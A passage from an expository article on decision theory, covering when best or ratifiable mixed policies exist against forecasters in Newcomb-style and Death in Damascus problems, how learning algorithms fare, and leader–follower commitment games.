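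To see why, take the lowest number that no policy's value exceeds, and choose a sequence of policies whose values approach it. Because the set of policies is bounded, some subsequence converges to a point. Because the set is closed, that point is itself a policy. Because the value is continuous, the value of that policy equals the number we started with.

The guarantee depends on the agent being able to choose the extreme probabilities, 0 and 1. In the version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 5, taking one box with probability *p* is worth 5 + 5*p*, so always taking one box earns 10. If she always had some chance of slipping, so that she could make *p* as close to 1 as she liked but never equal to 1, no available policy would be best, because she could always do better by raising *p*.

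### Why a ratifiable policy exists

With two options, A and B, the proof resembles the one for election forecasts. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes B, and let *D*(*p*) be the amount by which B's causal value exceeds A's when the forecaster responds to *p*. If *D*(0) is zero or negative, B is no better than A for an agent who always takes A, so always taking A is ratifiable. If *D*(1) is zero or positive, always taking B is ratifiable. In the remaining case, *D* is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must be zero at some *p* in between. The two options are equally good at that *p*, so the mixed choice is ratifiable.

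With three or more options there is no single difference to follow, so Bell and colleagues use Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem. For each policy, we find the options with the highest causal value given the forecaster's response to it, and collect every policy that uses only those options. If one option is best, the collection contains only the policy of choosing it outright, and if several tie, it contains all their mixtures. A policy is ratifiable if it belongs to its own collection, which makes it a fixed point of the rule that maps each policy to its collection.

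Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point if three conditions hold. The policies must form a closed and bounded set that contains every mixture of its members. The rule must assign each policy a non-empty collection that also contains every mixture of its members. Finally, if an option ranks highest for every policy in a sequence that approaches some policy, it must also rank highest for that policy, perhaps in a tie. A continuous response ensures this last condition.

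### When the two policies coincide and when they differ

In Bell and colleagues' asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, escaping Death is worth 10 in either city, while meeting him is worth 0 in Damascus and 5 in Aleppo. The man goes to Aleppo with probability *a*, and Death goes there with the same probability. Staying in Damascus is therefore worth 10*a*, and going to Aleppo is worth 5*a* + 10(1 − *a*) = 10 − 5*a*.

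| Probability of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The cities tie only at *a* = 2/3. Aleppo looks better for any smaller *a* and Damascus for any larger one, so no other policy is ratifiable. The value of the policy is (1 − *a*) × 10*a* + *a*(10 − 5*a*) = 20*a* − 15*a*², which also peaks at 2/3, so the only ratifiable policy is also the best one.

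They coincide because the payoffs stay the same when act and forecast trade places. Staying while Death waits in Aleppo is worth 10, and so is going while Death waits in Damascus. When the man raises *a* slightly, he goes to Aleppo more often and so does Death. Because of this symmetry, the two changes always affect his expected payoff equally, so when one effect is zero, the other is too.

Without that symmetry, the ratifiable policy can differ from the policy that is worth the most. In the version where surviving is worth 2 in Damascus and 1 in Aleppo, and dying is worth nothing, the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 1/3. If Death matches the man's probabilities, going to Aleppo with probability *x* is worth 3*x*(1 − *x*), so the ratifiable policy is worth about 0.67 and a fair coin is worth 0.75. The coin is not ratifiable, because for a man using the coin, staying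 is worth 1 and going is worth only 0.5.

The gap can be much larger. In Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 5, the best policy earns 10 and the only ratifiable one earns 5. Bell and colleagues also describe a decision in which the agent takes the first of two options with probability *p*. She gains 1 if she takes the first option, and loses 100(*p* − 1/2)² whichever she takes. The best policy is *p* = 0.505, which earns about 0.5. But the first option yields 1 more than the second whatever *p* is, so the only ratifiable policy is *p* = 1, which loses 24.

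Their coordination game has three ratifiable policies. The agent chooses *a* or *b*, and another player draws a choice from the same policy. The agent gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. If the agent chooses *a* with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 2*p* for *a* and 1 − *p* for *b*. The ratifiable policies are always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3, which gives both options the same expected payoff.

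These three policies earn 2, 1 and 2/3. The first is the only best policy, and the mixed choice earns less than any other policy she could adopt. If matching on *b* also earned 2, always taking *a* and always taking *b* would both be best. The theorems guarantee at least one policy of each kind, but there may be more than one, and a ratifiable policy may be a bad one.

### Harper's case for mixed choices

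Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, argues that needing a mixed choice in Death in Damascus doesn't count against the causal standard. He treats the case as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Many such games have an equilibrium only if the players can randomise, and game theorists don't see this as a flaw in looking for equilibria. If meeting Death is worth −100 and escaping is worth 0, choosing by a fair coin gives the man an expected value of −50 whatever Death does.

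He proposes that an agent should consider only ratifiable options, mixed choices included, and take the one with the highest causal value given her present beliefs. He tests the rule on Brian Skyrms's three-shell game. If the forecaster expects the agent to take the first shell, it puts 10 cents under it and nothing under the others. If it expects the second, it puts $10 under that shell and $100 under the third. If it expects the third, it puts $20 under that shell and $200 under the second.

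Taking the first shell for 10 cents is the only ratifiable outright choice, although another shell looks better unless she is more than 99.86% sure that the forecaster expected the first. If the forecaster matches her probabilities, the mixed choice of taking the second shell with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 1/3 is ratifiable and earns about $73. This answers the complaint that requiring ratifiability limits her to 10 cents. The best policy still earns more, about $83, by taking the second shell about 48% of the time.

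Harper also answers an example from Reed Richter. You and a partner each choose one of two options, and you expect your partner to choose as you do. You both get 10 if you both choose the first, 100 if you choose differently, and −1,000 if you both choose the second. Richter thinks you should choose the first option, which is not ratifiable, to avoid the loss of 1,000. But if your partner uses the same probabilities as you and randomises separately, choosing the first option with probability 0.9244 is ratifiable and earns 16.8 on average, compared with 10 for always choosing it.

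### Agents who cannot randomise

All this assumes that the agent can randomise in a way the forecaster can't foresee. If the agent can't, a finite list of outright choices still contains a best one on the policy standard but may contain no ratifiable one, as in Death in Damascus.

Harper thinks an agent may not need a coin to make a mixed choice. If a man's deliberation settles with him equally confident that he will go to either city, he has in effect become a chance device, and if he then chooses on a whim, he carries out the mixed choice. This reply works only if Death can't foresee whims. It also treats the man's confidence that he will go to a city as the chance that he will, whereas Joyce takes such confidence to measure how strongly an agent leans towards an option.

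A further difficulty arises in Ahmed's problem Dicing with Death, where a merchant in Damascus charges the man a small fee to toss an unpredictable coin. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu calculates the causal values when surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. The values of the two cities add up to 10, because Death is in one or the other, so at least one city is worth 5 or more. The toss can therefore never rank first, since it is worth 5 minus the fee. Yet if Death never errs about outright choices, the toss gives the man an even chance of living, while going straight to either city gives him none.

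Ahmed considers this a decisive objection to the causal standard. Lu replies that such a powerful forecaster is hard to reconcile with a coin he can't predict, and that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death makes his predictions. That demand is fair, and it applies equally to the existence theorems. They hold for any forecaster who reads policies and responds continuously, but they don't show whether a particular forecaster works that way.

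An agent may also be able to randomise but have good reason not to. Schwarz imagines a case where Death is right only 60% of the time, but Death's sister immediately kills anyone who ends up unsure what to do. Going outright to one city seems sensible, since it gives a 40% chance of surviving, but neither city is ratifiable. The theorems don't apply, because the sister's response changes abruptly as soon as the agent is at all uncertain. Harper calls cases with no ratifiable option pathological and accepts that the causal standard makes no recommendation in them. Schwarz wants a theory to cover as many cases as possible, though he is unsure what it should recommend here.

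### Recovering the best policy by causal reasoning

Neal showed that an agent who might be the forecaster's simulation can have a causal reason to take one box. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far this idea extends, and in particular when an agent's beliefs about which copy of herself she might be can make the best policy ratifiable. The best policy here is the one she would have wanted to commit to in advance, counting the forecaster's response to it.

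The guarantee holds only if the agent assigns a probability to being a simulation in the right way. Suppose a forecaster achieves 75% accuracy by tossing a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. "Halfing" gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each and divides the probability of tails equally between the real agent and the simulation, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirding" gives equal probability to each copy of the agent, one on heads and two on tails, so her chance of being the simulation is 1/3.

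With the usual prizes, thirding and halfing both favour taking one box. They disagree if the opaque box may hold 5 and the transparent box holds 2. Always taking one box then earns 3.75 on average, and always taking both earns 3.25. Under thirding, the causal advantage of taking one box is 1/3 × 5 − 2/3 × 2, or about 0.33. Under halfing, it is 1/4 × 5 − 3/4 × 2, or −0.25, so the agent would take both boxes and earn less on average.

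Thirding succeeds because a small change in the agent's policy affects the choice of every copy of her. If she gives each position a probability proportional to the expected number of copies in it, an option looks better than her current policy exactly when shifting a little probability towards that option would raise the policy's expected value. No such shift can improve the best policy, so the best policy is ratifiable.

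Cooper and colleagues show that a response can come from a fixed number of simulations only if it is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities that we can write without negative coefficients. They extend the method to any differentiable response, meaning one with a definite rate of change everywhere. The agent's beliefs then need to capture only the effects of small changes to her policy, and every best policy is again ratifiable. For a response that is merely continuous, they construct a series of approximate problems with ratifiable policies that approach the best ones. If the response may jump, no reasonable method of forming such beliefs works in every case.

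Under these beliefs, policies that aren't the best can also be ratifiable, as an example about twins shows. Dorothea and Theodora are under arrest, and each can cooperate with the other or testify against her. Theodora has to decide twice, with her memory erased in between, and she protects Dorothea only if she cooperates both times. In that case, Dorothea gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for testifying. Otherwise, Dorothea gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for testifying. When Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Theodora would cooperate with this probability if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and followed the majority with probability 5/6.

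If Dorothea counts copies, she should be 6/7 confident that she is one of the six simulations. Three policies are then ratifiable. Cooperating with probability 0.88 earns about 2.19, the most that any policy can earn, and never cooperating earns about 2.08. Cooperating with probability 0.36 earns about 1.68, the lowest of all. Dorothea therefore needs a further reason to choose among them.

Cooper and colleagues show that an agent could hold beliefs that support the best policy, and they suggest that she might adopt these beliefs even if the forecaster doesn't literally run a simulation. But a causal theorist who is certain that she is the real participant can decline to adopt them.

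### Why learning by trial may not find the policy

A program could try to learn a good policy from experience instead of calculating one. A value-based learner estimates the reward from each option, updates that estimate when it tries the option, and usually takes the option with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy. They assume that the learner takes inferior options less and less often, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Standard methods ensure this accuracy if the learner never stops trying every option.

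Suppose the learner settled on a policy that wasn't ratifiable. The forecaster's response would settle too, and the learner's estimates would approach the true payoffs under that policy. Some option would then have a higher estimate than one the learner was still taking, so the learner would change its policy, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled. In Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 5, such a learner can't settle on taking one box, because whenever it tries taking both, it gets 5 more than it would have with one.

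A learner that stops trying some options faces a weaker restriction. The options it still takes must have the same value, but one it has abandoned could be better. Always choosing the same option meets this condition, so such a learner could settle on taking one box. It still couldn't settle on the policy of *p* = 0.505 in the earlier example, because the values of the two options in that mixture differ by 1.

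Some learners can't settle even when the only ratifiable policy is also the best. An "epsilon-greedy" learner takes the option with the highest estimated value, except in a small and shrinking share of trials, when it chooses at random. In the symmetric Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, but this learner never uses equal probabilities and so never settles. It might visit each city half the time in the long run, but on each occasion it is nearly certain to go to one particular city. Death knows which, so the learner's chance of escape shrinks towards zero.

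Bell and colleagues prove that if an epsilon-greedy learner's long-run frequencies settle, the options it takes a positive share of the time must yield equal rewards when each is always chosen. In their asymmetric version, always staying in Damascus yields 0 and always going to Aleppo yields 5, so the learner can't settle into dividing its time between them. If its frequencies settle, it can expect at most about 5, compared with 6.67 for the best policy.

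Softmax learners can mix more evenly. They give each option a probability proportional to *e*^(estimate/temperature), where the estimate is the learner's estimate for that option. At a high temperature the probabilities are nearly equal, and as the temperature falls the learner increasingly favours the option with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues simulated these learners in asymmetric Death in Damascus, with temperature *n*^(−*α*) at step *n*, so a larger *α* means faster cooling. They ran at least 20,000 simulations for each value of *α*, and 510,000 for each of the values they examined most closely, between 0.5 and 0.55.

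They counted a run as successful if the learner's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps. This threshold separates learners near the best policy, for whom Aleppo yields about 6.67, from those who almost always go to Aleppo and get 5. With slow enough cooling, the learners reliably found the best policy. In their experiments, the slope of the success rate consistently changed abruptly at *α* = 0.5.

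Slow cooling does not always lead a learner to the best policy. Bell and colleagues designed the Repellor Problem, which has three options and a continuous response, so that its only ratifiable policy is to take each option with probability 1/3. That policy is also the best, with a reward of about 2.03. Any policy that gives some option a probability of 1/4 or less gets at most 1/3. But near equal probabilities, an option yields more reward when the learner takes it more often. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the options yield about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The learner therefore increases the probability that is already too high, and its policy moves away from the equal mixture.

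They prove that the probability of the learner's policy settling is zero. The proof covers learners that keep trying every option, update all their estimates at the same rate, and respond more and more sharply to small differences between those estimates, as a softmax learner does when its temperature falls slowly to zero.

Bell and colleagues have only a conjecture about a simpler game. The learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities, and it gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The only ratifiable policy is to play each option a third of the time. They believe that slowly cooling softmax learners never settle on this policy, and that epsilon-greedy learners don't even reach stable long-run frequencies. In five runs, an epsilon-greedy learner kept switching between options at longer and longer intervals. Failing to settle is not obviously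 bad for the learner in this game, because the equal mixture loses 3 per round on average, while always choosing rock would lead to a draw every time.

These failures arise because the programs assign values to options. Bell and colleagues report that earlier studies of learners that assign values directly to policies usually found that these learners settle on the best policy among those they consider. They suggest a similar approach in which a program learns to predict the payoff of a whole policy, but leave open how practical it would be.

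The program that searches over policies in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also behaves optimally in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the coordination game. But it starts with the forecaster's accuracy and the full table of payoffs, so in these problems it calculates the best policy without having to learn anything.

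## When no best option exists even with mixed choices

The guarantees for mixed choices assume that the forecaster's response changes smoothly as the policy changes, and that the forecaster does not foresee the agent's random draw. If the response jumps, there may be no policy with the highest value. If the forecaster can foresee the draw or punish randomness, there may be no ratifiable policy.

### A response that jumps

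In the constructed variant of Newcomb's problem discussed earlier, the forecaster reads the agent's exact probability *p* of one-boxing and fills the opaque box only if *p* exceeds 1/2. On average, a policy with *p* above 1/2 earns $1,000,000 + $1,000(1 − *p*), and any other policy earns $1,000(1 − *p*).

| Probability of one-boxing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $500 |
| 0.501 | $1,000,499 |
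| 0.51 | $1,000,490 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 |

For any *p* above 1/2, the agent can gain $500 × (*p* − 1/2) by moving halfway from *p* to 1/2. Her payoff approaches $1,000,500 as *p* approaches 1/2, but no policy reaches that amount.

The proof that a best policy exists fails at its last step. The policies 0.51, 0.501 and 0.5001 approach 0.5, which the agent can adopt, but 0.5 earns $500, not the $1,000,500 that the other payoffs approach. An agent who always has some chance of slipping also has no best policy, but in her case it's because she can't adopt the policy that her options approach.

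The jump is not a problem for the causal standard. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one under every policy, so always taking both is ratifiable, although it earns only $1,000.

The example also needs a forecaster who can read *p* exactly. As Bell and colleagues noted, a forecaster who estimates *p* by sampling responds continuously to it, so a best policy exists. For example, the forecaster might run the agent's decision procedure an odd number of times and fill the box if most runs take one box. Neal worked out the case of three runs, and the same calculation works for larger numbers.

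| Runs | Best probability of one-boxing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 |
| 101 | 0.703 | $1,000,287 |
| 1,001 | 0.571 | $1,000,426 |

With more runs, the agent can safely take both boxes more often, because an unlucky majority becomes less likely. The best probability of taking both boxes moves towards 1/2, and the payoff moves towards $1,000,500. Every number of runs, however large, has a best policy.

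### Three changes that restore a best policy

The smallest change is to have the forecaster also fill the box at exactly *p* = 1/2. Choosing *p* = 1/2 then earns $1,000,500, more than any other policy. Neal mentions a way of scoring forecasts of policies that counts one-boxing as a correct forecast if *p* is at least 1/2, and two-boxing as correct if *p* is at most 1/2. Both forecasts are correct at exactly 1/2, so a forecaster who fills the box there is as accurate as one who leaves it empty, but only the first gives the agent a best policy.

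More generally, a jump does not prevent a best policy from existing if the value at the jump is at least as high as the values that nearby policies approach. A function with this property at every point is upper semicontinuous, and it always reaches a maximum on a closed and bounded set.

We could instead require the forecast to be right with probability at least 0.9. A forecaster who has to name an act and can't foresee the random draw is right with probability at most the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Only policies with *p* at most 0.1 or at least 0.9 can therefore meet the requirement. Policies with *p* at most 0.1 earn at most $1,000. Among those with *p* at least 0.9, the best is *p* = 0.9, which earns $1,000,100.

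This depends on the words "at least". If the forecast had to be right with probability *more than* 0.9, then *p* = 0.9 would not be allowed, and the payoffs would approach $1,000,100 without reaching it. A more basic problem is that the requirement, which appears to concern the forecaster, works by removing policies from the agent's list. An agent with a suitable random device could still one-box with probability 0.6, and a forecaster who can't foresee the draw could not then be right 90% of the time. We would have to explain why the agent can't adopt that policy, or say what the forecaster does if she adopts it.

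Nozick's rule covers every policy by leaving the opaque box empty for anyone expected to randomise. Under it, always taking one box earns $1,000,000, while taking one box with probability *p* = 0.999 earns $1 on average. The payoff jumps by $1,000,000 at *p* = 1, just as it does at 1/2 in the threshold example, but a best policy exists here because the higher payoff occurs at *p* = 1 itself.

A best policy can therefore exist even when the forecaster's response is discontinuous. But providing a best policy is a weak argument for Nozick's rule, since a forecaster who fills the box with probability *p* also makes always taking one box the best policy, and that response has no jump.

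### A jump that leaves no ratifiable policy

The threshold example has a ratifiable policy but no best one, whereas another constructed example has a best policy but no ratifiable one. Suppose the man likes Aleppo and Damascus equally and goes to Aleppo with probability *a*. Death reads his policy and waits in whichever city the man is more likely to visit, or in Damascus if the two are equally likely.

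If *a* is at most 1/2, Death waits in Damascus, and the man survives with probability *a*. If *a* is above 1/2, Death waits in Aleppo, and he survives with probability 1 − *a*. The single best policy is therefore to toss a fair coin, which gives him an even chance of surviving. But this policy isn't ratifiable, because a man who is sure that he is using the coin knows that Death is in Damascus, and so knows that going straight to Aleppo would save him.

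No other policy is ratifiable either. Death always waits in a city the man might choose under his policy, and the other city would then be safe. If Death tossed a fair coin of his own whenever the man was equally likely to choose either city, the man's policy of tossing a coin would become ratifiable, because both cities would be equally dangerous.

The man's chance of surviving rises steadily to 1/2 and then falls, with no jump, even though Death's response jumps at 1/2. That continuity is enough for a best policy to exist, but a ratifiable policy also depends on the value of each city taken separately, and those values jump.

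### Committing first when ties go against the leader

Jumps can occur even without an arbitrary forecasting rule, when a second player learns the first player's policy and then does whatever is best for itself. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, study games where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower chooses a best reply. Their main result is that committing first is an advantage, in the sense that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as in the game without commitment.

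If the leader commits to a mixed choice, the follower knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. The follower's own interests then determine its response rule, except when two replies tie for best. Game theorists often assume that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, uses a small example to show that if the follower breaks them against the leader, there may be no best commitment.

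The payoffs in the example fit a train inspector who cares only about catching people without tickets, and a passenger who wants to buy a ticket only if there will be an inspection. Each cell gives the inspector's payoff first.

| | Passenger has no ticket | Passenger buys a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Don't inspect | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the inspector commits to inspecting with probability *p*, the passenger expects 1 − *p* from travelling without a ticket and *p* from buying one. She therefore travels without a ticket if *p* is below 1/2 and buys one if *p* is above 1/2. The inspector earns *p* in the first case and nothing in the second, so he wants to inspect as often as he can without persuading her to buy a ticket.

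If the inspector inspects with probability exactly 1/2, the passenger is indifferent between buying a ticket and travelling without one. If she then travels without a ticket, he earns 1/2, the most he can get. If she buys one, he earns nothing, and he can only approach earnings of 1/2 by inspecting with probability 0.49, 0.499 and so on.

Sinha proves that a best commitment always exists when ties favour the leader. The proof uses the set of all pairs of a commitment and a best reply to it. If a sequence of these pairs approaches a limit, the reply in the limit is a best reply to the commitment in the limit, although other replies may be equally good. The set is therefore closed and bounded, and the leader's payoff varies continuously over it, so the payoff reaches a maximum. When ties go against the leader, each commitment is worth only what the leader gets from the worst of the tied replies,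 and this value can drop suddenly when a tie appears.

A best option can also fail to exist when the leader chooses a number instead of a set of probabilities. In an example from *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games* (2026), the leader chooses *z* to minimise a cost that equals *z* − 1 for every *z* above 0. At *z* = 0, several replies are possible, and the worst makes the cost 0. The leader can bring the cost as close to −1 as it likes but can never reach it.

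*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) restates a seemingly reassuring result by von Stengel and Zamir: in almost all finite games, a leader can come as close as it likes to the best payoff it could get if ties went its way, even when they go against it. "Almost all" means that if the players' payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of an exception would be zero.

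There are exceptions, such as when the follower gets the same payoff whatever happens. Every reply is then tied, so a hostile follower can always choose the one that is worst for the leader.

Bulinski and colleagues then prove that in almost all games, there is only one best commitment under friendly ties. It is either an outright choice to which the follower has only one best reply, or a mixed choice to which the follower has another best reply that leaves the leader worse off.

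The inspector's game shows why a mixed commitment tends to be vulnerable. As long as the passenger's reply stays the same, the inspector's payoff changes at a constant rate as *p* changes. If that rate isn't zero, he can keep moving *p* in the direction that raises his payoff until he reaches an outright choice or her reply is about to change. A best commitment that is mixed therefore lies where the follower is indifferent between replies, and the leader would be indifferent between them too only by coincidence.

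Together, the two results imply that in almost every game where the leader's best commitment is mixed when ties go in the leader's favour, no best commitment exists when ties go against the leader. The leader can still get arbitrarily close to the best payoff possible under favourable ties, but only one commitment achieves that payoff, and it is worth less when ties go against the leader.

This problem does not occur in zero-sum games, because replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader. Death in Damascus is such a game if Death gains whatever the man loses. That is why Death's choice of city did not affect the man's chances when the man was equally likely to go to either.

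Getting close to the best payoff can also be risky. If the inspector inspects with probability 0.499, the passenger gains only 0.002 by travelling without a ticket. If the passenger misjudges the odds slightly and buys one, the inspector's payoff falls from 0.499 to zero. Bulinski and colleagues warn that a follower who makes small mistakes, or who accepts small losses, can cause this kind of loss whenever the leader gets too close to a vulnerable commitment. They also show that the possible loss is rarely tiny. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −*W* and *W*, and *W* is large, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and the loss is at most *Δ* is no more than a constant times *Δ*/*W*.

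### Randomness that the forecaster can foresee

A mixed choice helps the man in Damascus only if Death can't foresee its outcome. A forecaster may be able to predict an outcome that looks random to the agent. Neal imagines a participant who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She probably doesn't know the sum before she works it out, but a forecaster who could simulate her thoughts in enough detail might know it.

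In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz applies this idea to an agent who uses no device and simply remains undecided. He treats indecision as a state of mind that, like a decision, eventually causes an act. But with indecision, as far as the agent can tell, chance determines which act results, and the probability of each act matches how strongly the agent is inclined towards it.

In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, every decision problem has either a ratifiable option or a stable state of indecision. Skyrms assumes that being undecided is worth the average of the options' values, weighted by how strongly the agent leans towards each. If dying is worth −10 and surviving 0, a man who leans equally towards both cities values each at −5. Being undecided is then also worth −5, so he has no reason to leave that state.

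Now suppose Death can foresee how the indecision will end. The man will die whichever city he finally goes to, so being undecided is worth −10. He still thinks Death is equally likely to be in Aleppo or Damascus. If he were to decide firmly on either city instead, he would have an even chance of surviving, which is worth −5. Both cities now look better than remaining undecided, but each stops looking better as soon as he decides on it.

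This failure can occur without a jump in the man's chance of surviving, which is zero under every policy if Death always foresees where he will go. The existence theorem for ratifiable policies doesn't apply here because it assumes that the forecaster can't foresee the result of the random draw.

To make the case more vivid, Schwarz supposes that Death is right about firm choices only 60% of the time but always right about how indecision ends.

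| What the man does | Chance of surviving | Chance if he had firmly chosen another option |
|---|---|---|
| Firmly chooses Aleppo | 40% | 60% in Damascus |
| Firmly chooses Damascus | 40% | 60% in Aleppo |
| Remains undecided, leaning equally to both | 0% | 50% in either city |

Leaning more towards one city doesn't help. If he is 70% inclined to go to Aleppo, there is a 70% chance that Death is waiting there, so firmly deciding to stay in Damascus would give him a 70% chance of surviving. However undecided he is, at least one firm choice would give him a 50% chance or better of surviving, while remaining undecided gives him none.

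It is tempting to say that he should firmly choose a city, and that it doesn't matter which. Schwarz feels the force of this. Whichever city the man chooses, he will think that the other would have been safer, but he also knows that he would have thought the same about that one. Requiring a ratifiable choice rules out both cities, and requiring a stable state of indecision rules out remaining undecided. (Schwarz's further case, Dionysos in Damascus, does have a ratifiable option, but a dreadful one.)

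### Whether an equilibrium of belief is enough

In a comment on the post, Gallow replied that an equilibrium does exist. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees one for the agent's beliefs about what he will do, whatever we count as his options. Gallow illustrated this by adding indecision as an option.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −10 | 0 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −10 |
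| Remain undecided | −10 | −10 |

The equilibrium gives probability 1/2 to each city and 0 to remaining undecided. With those beliefs, each city is worth −5 and remaining undecided is worth −10, so the man has no reason to become more confident of any option.

But a man who thinks he is equally likely to go to either city seems to be undecided. If indecision is also one of his options, the theory both requires and forbids it. Gallow concludes that causal theorists who rely on deliberation shouldn't count indecision as an option. This removes the contradiction and keeps the equilibrium between the two cities. He is still unhappy with their theory, partly because its treatment of indecision depends so heavily on whether indecision counts as an option.

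Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't a further option, but he thinks it may still be the solution to a decision problem. Any theory that allows this has to account for the possibility that someone may punish indecision, either directly or by foreseeing how it will end. Gallow's equilibrium is stable only if we value indecision as an average of the two cities, which leaves out this danger. If we include the danger, the theory doesn't recommend being undecided, so it doesn't contradict itself.

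Gallow's equilibrium describes beliefs the man could hold without any pressure to revise them, and Brouwer's theorem shows that such beliefs exist. But the equilibrium doesn't show him a good way to act. In the version with 60% accuracy, his equilibrium beliefs imply that either city gives him a 50% chance of surviving, but he can't achieve that chance. He is certain to die if he acts from indecision, and he has a 40% chance of surviving if he makes a firm choice.

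Schwarz thinks decision theory should provide instructions for building an ideal agent, connecting beliefs and desires with behaviour. Gallow's reply doesn't provide these, though someone who wants only a theory of rational belief during deliberation can accept it. We could add that an agent acts once he is certain what he will do, but that would cover only problems with a ratifiable option.

Their exchange also addressed what the causal standard requires at a given moment. Gallow described the orthodox view, which Armendt defends, as permitting an option at a given moment if and only if it has the highest expected value then. On this view, some option is always permissible, because one city ranks first or the two tie. But if the man is confident that he will go to Aleppo, he is not permitted to go there.

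Schwarz accepted this description, provided that permissibility is judged at the time of choice. If you will learn tonight which of two options is better, both may be permissible today, but only one will be when you choose tomorrow. Waiting does not help the man in Damascus, because when he makes a firm choice, he will think that the other city is safer, so the standard will not permit his choice at that moment.

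On the evidential standard, the two cities tie for best and remaining undecided comes last, because the man has a 40% chance of surviving given that he firmly chooses either city. The policy standard gives the same ranking if we let the forecast depend on the outcome of his indecision as well as on his inclinations. If he slightly preferred to die at home, staying in Damascus would be the only best choice on both standards.

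Therefore, only the causal standard lacks a stable answer in Schwarz's case. In the threshold version of Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the causal standard recommends taking both boxes, but no policy is best by the policy standard. The evidential standard recommends taking one box if the agent must choose outright. If she can choose among policies and treats each as an option, no policy is best by the evidential standard either, because adopting a policy is evidence of how the forecaster responded to it.

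## How to choose when no option is uniquely best

An agent still has to choose when no option is uniquely best. If several options tie for best, she can pick any of them. If policies keep improving toward a limit that none of them reaches, she can keep her loss small by picking one close to the limit. The choice is harder when settling on any option makes another look better, and philosophers disagree about what she should do then.

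### Picking between tied options

If two envelopes hold $10 each, the agent has no reason to prefer either, and she doesn't need a reason to take one. She can pick, meaning that she takes one without judging it better than the other.

A forecaster may still care how she picks. Suppose the forecaster earns $5 for correctly predicting which envelope she will take. If she picks on a whim, the forecaster will be right about half the time. If she always takes the envelope on the left, a forecaster who knows her habit will always be right, and the habit costs her nothing. Her own payoffs don't determine how well the forecaster does. The ticket inspector had the same problem, since a passenger who was indifferent about buying a ticket could reduce his earnings from 1/2 to nothing.

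The envelopes stay tied however she breaks the tie, but in Death in Damascus the way the man breaks ties may remove the tie itself. If he finds the two cities equally attractive, they are equally good only while he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either. If he usually breaks ties in favour of Damascus, his home, and knows that Death has noticed, he should expect Death there, so Aleppo looks better. He can pick only if he can't foresee how he will pick. Even then, the city he picks won't be ratifiable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as an open question whether an outright choice that emerges from such balanced deliberation is rational.

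### Settling for a policy that is nearly best

When payoffs approach a limit that no policy reaches, the agent can decide how far below the limit she will accept and adopt any policy within that distance. In the threshold version of Newcomb's problem, the limit is $1,000,500, and one-boxing with probability 1/2 + *d* earns $1,000*d* less than that. If she is willing to give up $1, she can one-box with probability 0.501.

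She chose wrongly by the usual definition of a best option, because a probability of 0.5005 would have earned her another 50 cents. Gallow discusses a purer case in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. God asks you to name a natural number and gives you that many days in heaven. Whatever number you name, a larger one would have been better, yet it seems absurd to conclude that you may not name any. As Gallow puts it, "Everyone's sin is no one's sin." Passing up a better option is normally a fault, but here nobody can avoid it.

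This answers the charge that every choice is wrong, but on its own it would also excuse naming the number 1. In the threshold problem, requiring a choice within a stated distance of the limit rules out careless choices. The heaven problem has no limit to be close to, so every number falls infinitely short. The best you can do is set a target, such as a million days, but the problem gives no basis for choosing one.

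In practice, effort and the risk of being too close to the jump help to set the distance. Halving *d* gains the agent $500*d*, so if she values the effort of each halving at one cent, it stops being worthwhile once *d* is below 0.00002. If we subtract the value of that effort from her payoffs, a best policy may exist. The inspector also faced the risk of being too close to the jump. If the forecaster might misread the agent's probability by up to 0.01, it could mistake 0.501 for 0.491 and leave the box empty, and she would average only $499. If she one-boxes with probability 0.52, she averages $20 less than the limit, but the forecaster would still fill the box despite any such mistake.

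### Dilemma, silence and indeterminacy

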